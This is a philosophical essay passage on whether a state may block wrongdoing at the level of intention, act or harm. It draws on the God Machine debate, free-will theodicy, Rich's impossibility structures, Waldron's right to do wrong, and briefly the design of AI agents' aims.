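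Frankfurt's argument is therefore only a partial defence of the God Machine. It is hardly needed for the Sysop, because citizens there can still decide to kill, try to do it and be to blame for trying. Under the Sysop, the argument matters only for people who choose not to kill. A woman who spares her enemy could not have killed him anyway, but she may still deserve credit for her decision if the Sysop played no part in it.

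Diéguez and Véliz offer a different defence of moral enhancement. They point out that a virtuous person doesn't consider murder at all, yet nobody thinks she is less free than a criminal. Homicide has also become much rarer in Europe over the centuries, as education, living standards and institutions improved, and this has not made Europeans less free. The argument works for treatments that strengthen people's self-control. It doesn't support the God Machine, because virtuous people and modern Europeans can still kill.

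Blocks that act outside the mind avoid most of these difficulties, but they don't morally improve anyone. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* observes that a person who has lost only his freedom of action might keep all his immoral motives. Sparrow's example is a sedative gas that interrupts an assault without morally improving the attacker. That doesn't matter to a government that wants only to prevent the assault.

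### Why God might let people do harm

Religious philosophers have long debated a similar problem: why an all-powerful and perfectly good God would let people harm one another. A common answer, the *free-will defence*, is that free creatures are worth having and that God can't make them free without letting them do wrong.

In *The Irrelevance of the Free Will Defence* (1978), Steven Boër replied that this explains wrong choices but not the suffering they cause. God could let people choose freely and prevent the harmful results through apparent coincidences. A murderer might take aim and fire, only for the gun to jam, leaving the victim unhurt. Boër's God blocks the harm, much as the Sysop does.

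Richard Swinburne, a philosopher who defends Christian belief, holds that people who can't hurt one another have little real responsibility for one another. In *Is There a God?* (1996) he imagines a father who asks his elder son to look after the younger one but says he will watch every move and step in at the first mistake. The elder son could fairly object that his father hasn't really trusted him with anything. Swinburne also holds that being of use is good for the victim, whose suffering gives other people choices that matter.

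Persson and Savulescu answer this kind of argument with Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. Ivan Karamazov tells his brother about parents who abuse their small daughter, and asks why man should "know that diabolical good and evil when it costs so much". James Sterba's *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019) compares God to a just state, which restricts the less important freedoms of wrongdoers to protect the more important freedoms of their victims. Sterba argues that a good God would prevent at least the most terrible consequences of wrongdoing and could leave people to deal with the rest.

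Swinburne's example of the two brothers supports Sterba more than it first seems to. A father who let the elder boy decide on meals, games and bedtimes, but kept the rat poison locked away, would still have given him real responsibility. Swinburne accepts that there must be some limit to the suffering God allows. He and Sterba therefore disagree about where the limit should be, and any limit God has set has allowed genocide.

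Swinburne's position also depends on the hope that God will make it up to victims after death. A government that left murder possible to preserve people's moral responsibility would have no way to compensate the people killed.

### When everyone knows that the harm will fail

Boër's proposal works best if nobody notices the pattern. If half of all shots at close range would normally kill, the chance of twenty in a row failing by luck is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. People would soon realise that guns don't work on people, whereas the Sysop's citizens would know this from the start.

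If everybody trusts a block on harm, firing a gun at somebody is no longer an attempt to kill him, because people can't seriously intend what they are certain won't happen. The shot might still be an insult, like spitting at someone's feet, or a joke. Rich relies on a similar point when he says that a failed attempt tells us little about a person who knew of the block. So the block also gets rid of murderous intentions, without interfering with anyone's mind.

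A person in such a world would still face some serious questions. He could wish his rival dead and ask himself whether he would kill him if he could, as Plato's readers do when they think about Gyges's ring. He could also wrong his rival in any way the block didn't cover. But he would never have the power to kill someone and have to decide whether to use it. Swinburne regards that as a great loss, though most potential victims presumably would not.

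Some evidence suggests that people take cruelty seriously even when it can't hurt anyone. In 2006 Mel Slater and colleagues repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a virtual woman. They told 34 volunteers to give her electric shocks whenever she answered a question wrongly. The volunteers knew that neither she nor the shocks were real, but those who could see and hear her still reacted as if the situation were real, and a few stopped before the end. However, the experiment was new to them. People who play violent video games every day shoot characters without hesitation, and someone who had grown up with harmless guns might feel the same way about shooting a neighbour.

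Real blocks are rarely certain to work, and this keeps the choices serious. If people believe that one shot in a hundred will get past the block, firing at somebody for fun is like playing Russian roulette on him with a hundred-chambered revolver. The danger is that people will grow careless. Let *e* be the share of harmful attempts that the block stops, and suppose that people make *k* times as many attempts because they feel safe. The harm that remains, as a share of what there was before, is

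(1 − *e*) × *k*.

If the block stops 99% of attempts and people make ten times as many, harm falls by 90% instead of 99%. If they make a hundred times as many, harm doesn't fall at all. A government that relies on such a block would still have to teach people that shooting at each other is wrong, and might still have to punish those who do it.

### Rich's line at thought

Rich would limit blocking according to the state of mind an offence requires. His newspaper article *The Perfect Non-Crime* (2012) discusses the drunk-proof car alongside a more speculative scheme to put drugs in the public water supply to remove people's desire to commit crimes. His conclusion, quoted in Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, is that the state may make *strict-liability* offences impossible. These are offences that people can commit whatever their state of mind, such as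 drunk driving or selling tainted medicine. He rejects what he calls perfect prevention for murder, robbery, rape and arson, which require a guilty state of mind, because it threatens people's right to be free in their thoughts, "even when those thoughts turn to crime".

He has a point about blocks that would have to tell a thief from someone who had made a mistake. But many blocks work without detecting anyone's intentions. A flak jacket protects its wearer from an accidental blow as well as from an attempted murder, and an immobiliser stops an owner who has lost his key as well as a thief. Such devices don't interfere with thought, but they sometimes stop lawful acts, as the jacket would if someone struck its wearer in self-defence.

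Whether the state may block an offence therefore seems to depend less on how the law defines the offence than on whether the block targets the intention, the act or the harm. This fits Rich's law-review article better than his newspaper one. In the law-review article, impossibility structures do not interfere with a criminal's decisions, and Rich says people would probably find a compulsory drug against antisocial urges "exceedingly intrusive".

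American law draws a similar line, with exceptions. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for keeping obscene films at home, partly because it held that the state has no business controlling people's private thoughts. But in *Washington v. Harper* (1990), it let prisons forcibly give antipsychotic drugs to seriously mentally ill inmates if they are dangerous and the treatment is in their medical interest. Courts and doctors have also used drugs to suppress the sexual urges of some sex offenders.

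Drugs that people choose for themselves raise fewer problems. Sparrow accepts that someone may use a drug to control his own later behaviour, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Diéguez and Véliz describe an experiment on 60 Dutch students in which a weak electric current, applied to part of the brain, reduced their bias when they responded to Moroccan names. They think the current increased the students' control over their reactions. If a student who disliked his own prejudice asked for this treatment, it would help him to act on his own judgement, but if the state gave it to him secretly, the state would be controlling his mind, even if he behaved just as well.

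Persson and Savulescu don't expect anyone to build the God Machine in the foreseeable future. Controlling thoughts would be much easier if the thinker ran on a computer. *Sims and Vulnerability*, a paper on the ethics of creating emulated minds, describes a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to have a child. The child will carry a hidden device that only Balthasar can use to alter its personality or kill it. Anyone who ran an emulated mind on their own hardware might have much the same power over it.

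Building a machine's aims from the start is different from altering existing ones. *'Hard AI Crime'* distinguishes AI agents that care impartially about other people's interests from agents that check each option against the law and discard the unlawful ones. The first kind would rarely form a harmful intention, and the second would drop it before acting. If the agent is only a tool, neither design takes any freedom from it. If it is a digital mind with interests of its own, altering its aims later would raise the same objections as the God Machine.

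### Waldron on the right to do wrong

Waldron's right to do wrong, which lets other people criticise a wrongdoer but not stop him, helps to explain why thoughts deserve this protection. Besides the lottery winner, Waldron gives the example of someone who supports a racist political organisation. He argues that if rights protected only good or morally neutral choices, they would protect little that matters. The decisions that shape who a person becomes usually include some wrong options, so protecting those decisions means protecting some wrongs.

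This gives nobody a right to kill. But a person's character also depends on whom he hates, what he imagines doing to them and whether he talks himself out of it, and none of this hurts anybody until he acts. If blocking the act or the harm would protect his victim equally well, changing his mind interferes with his character without making her any safer. The case for blocking the intention is strongest when a later block would probably fail, as it might with a virologist who could secretly make and release a deadly virus. Even then, the machine would have to read everyone's thoughts to find the virologist.
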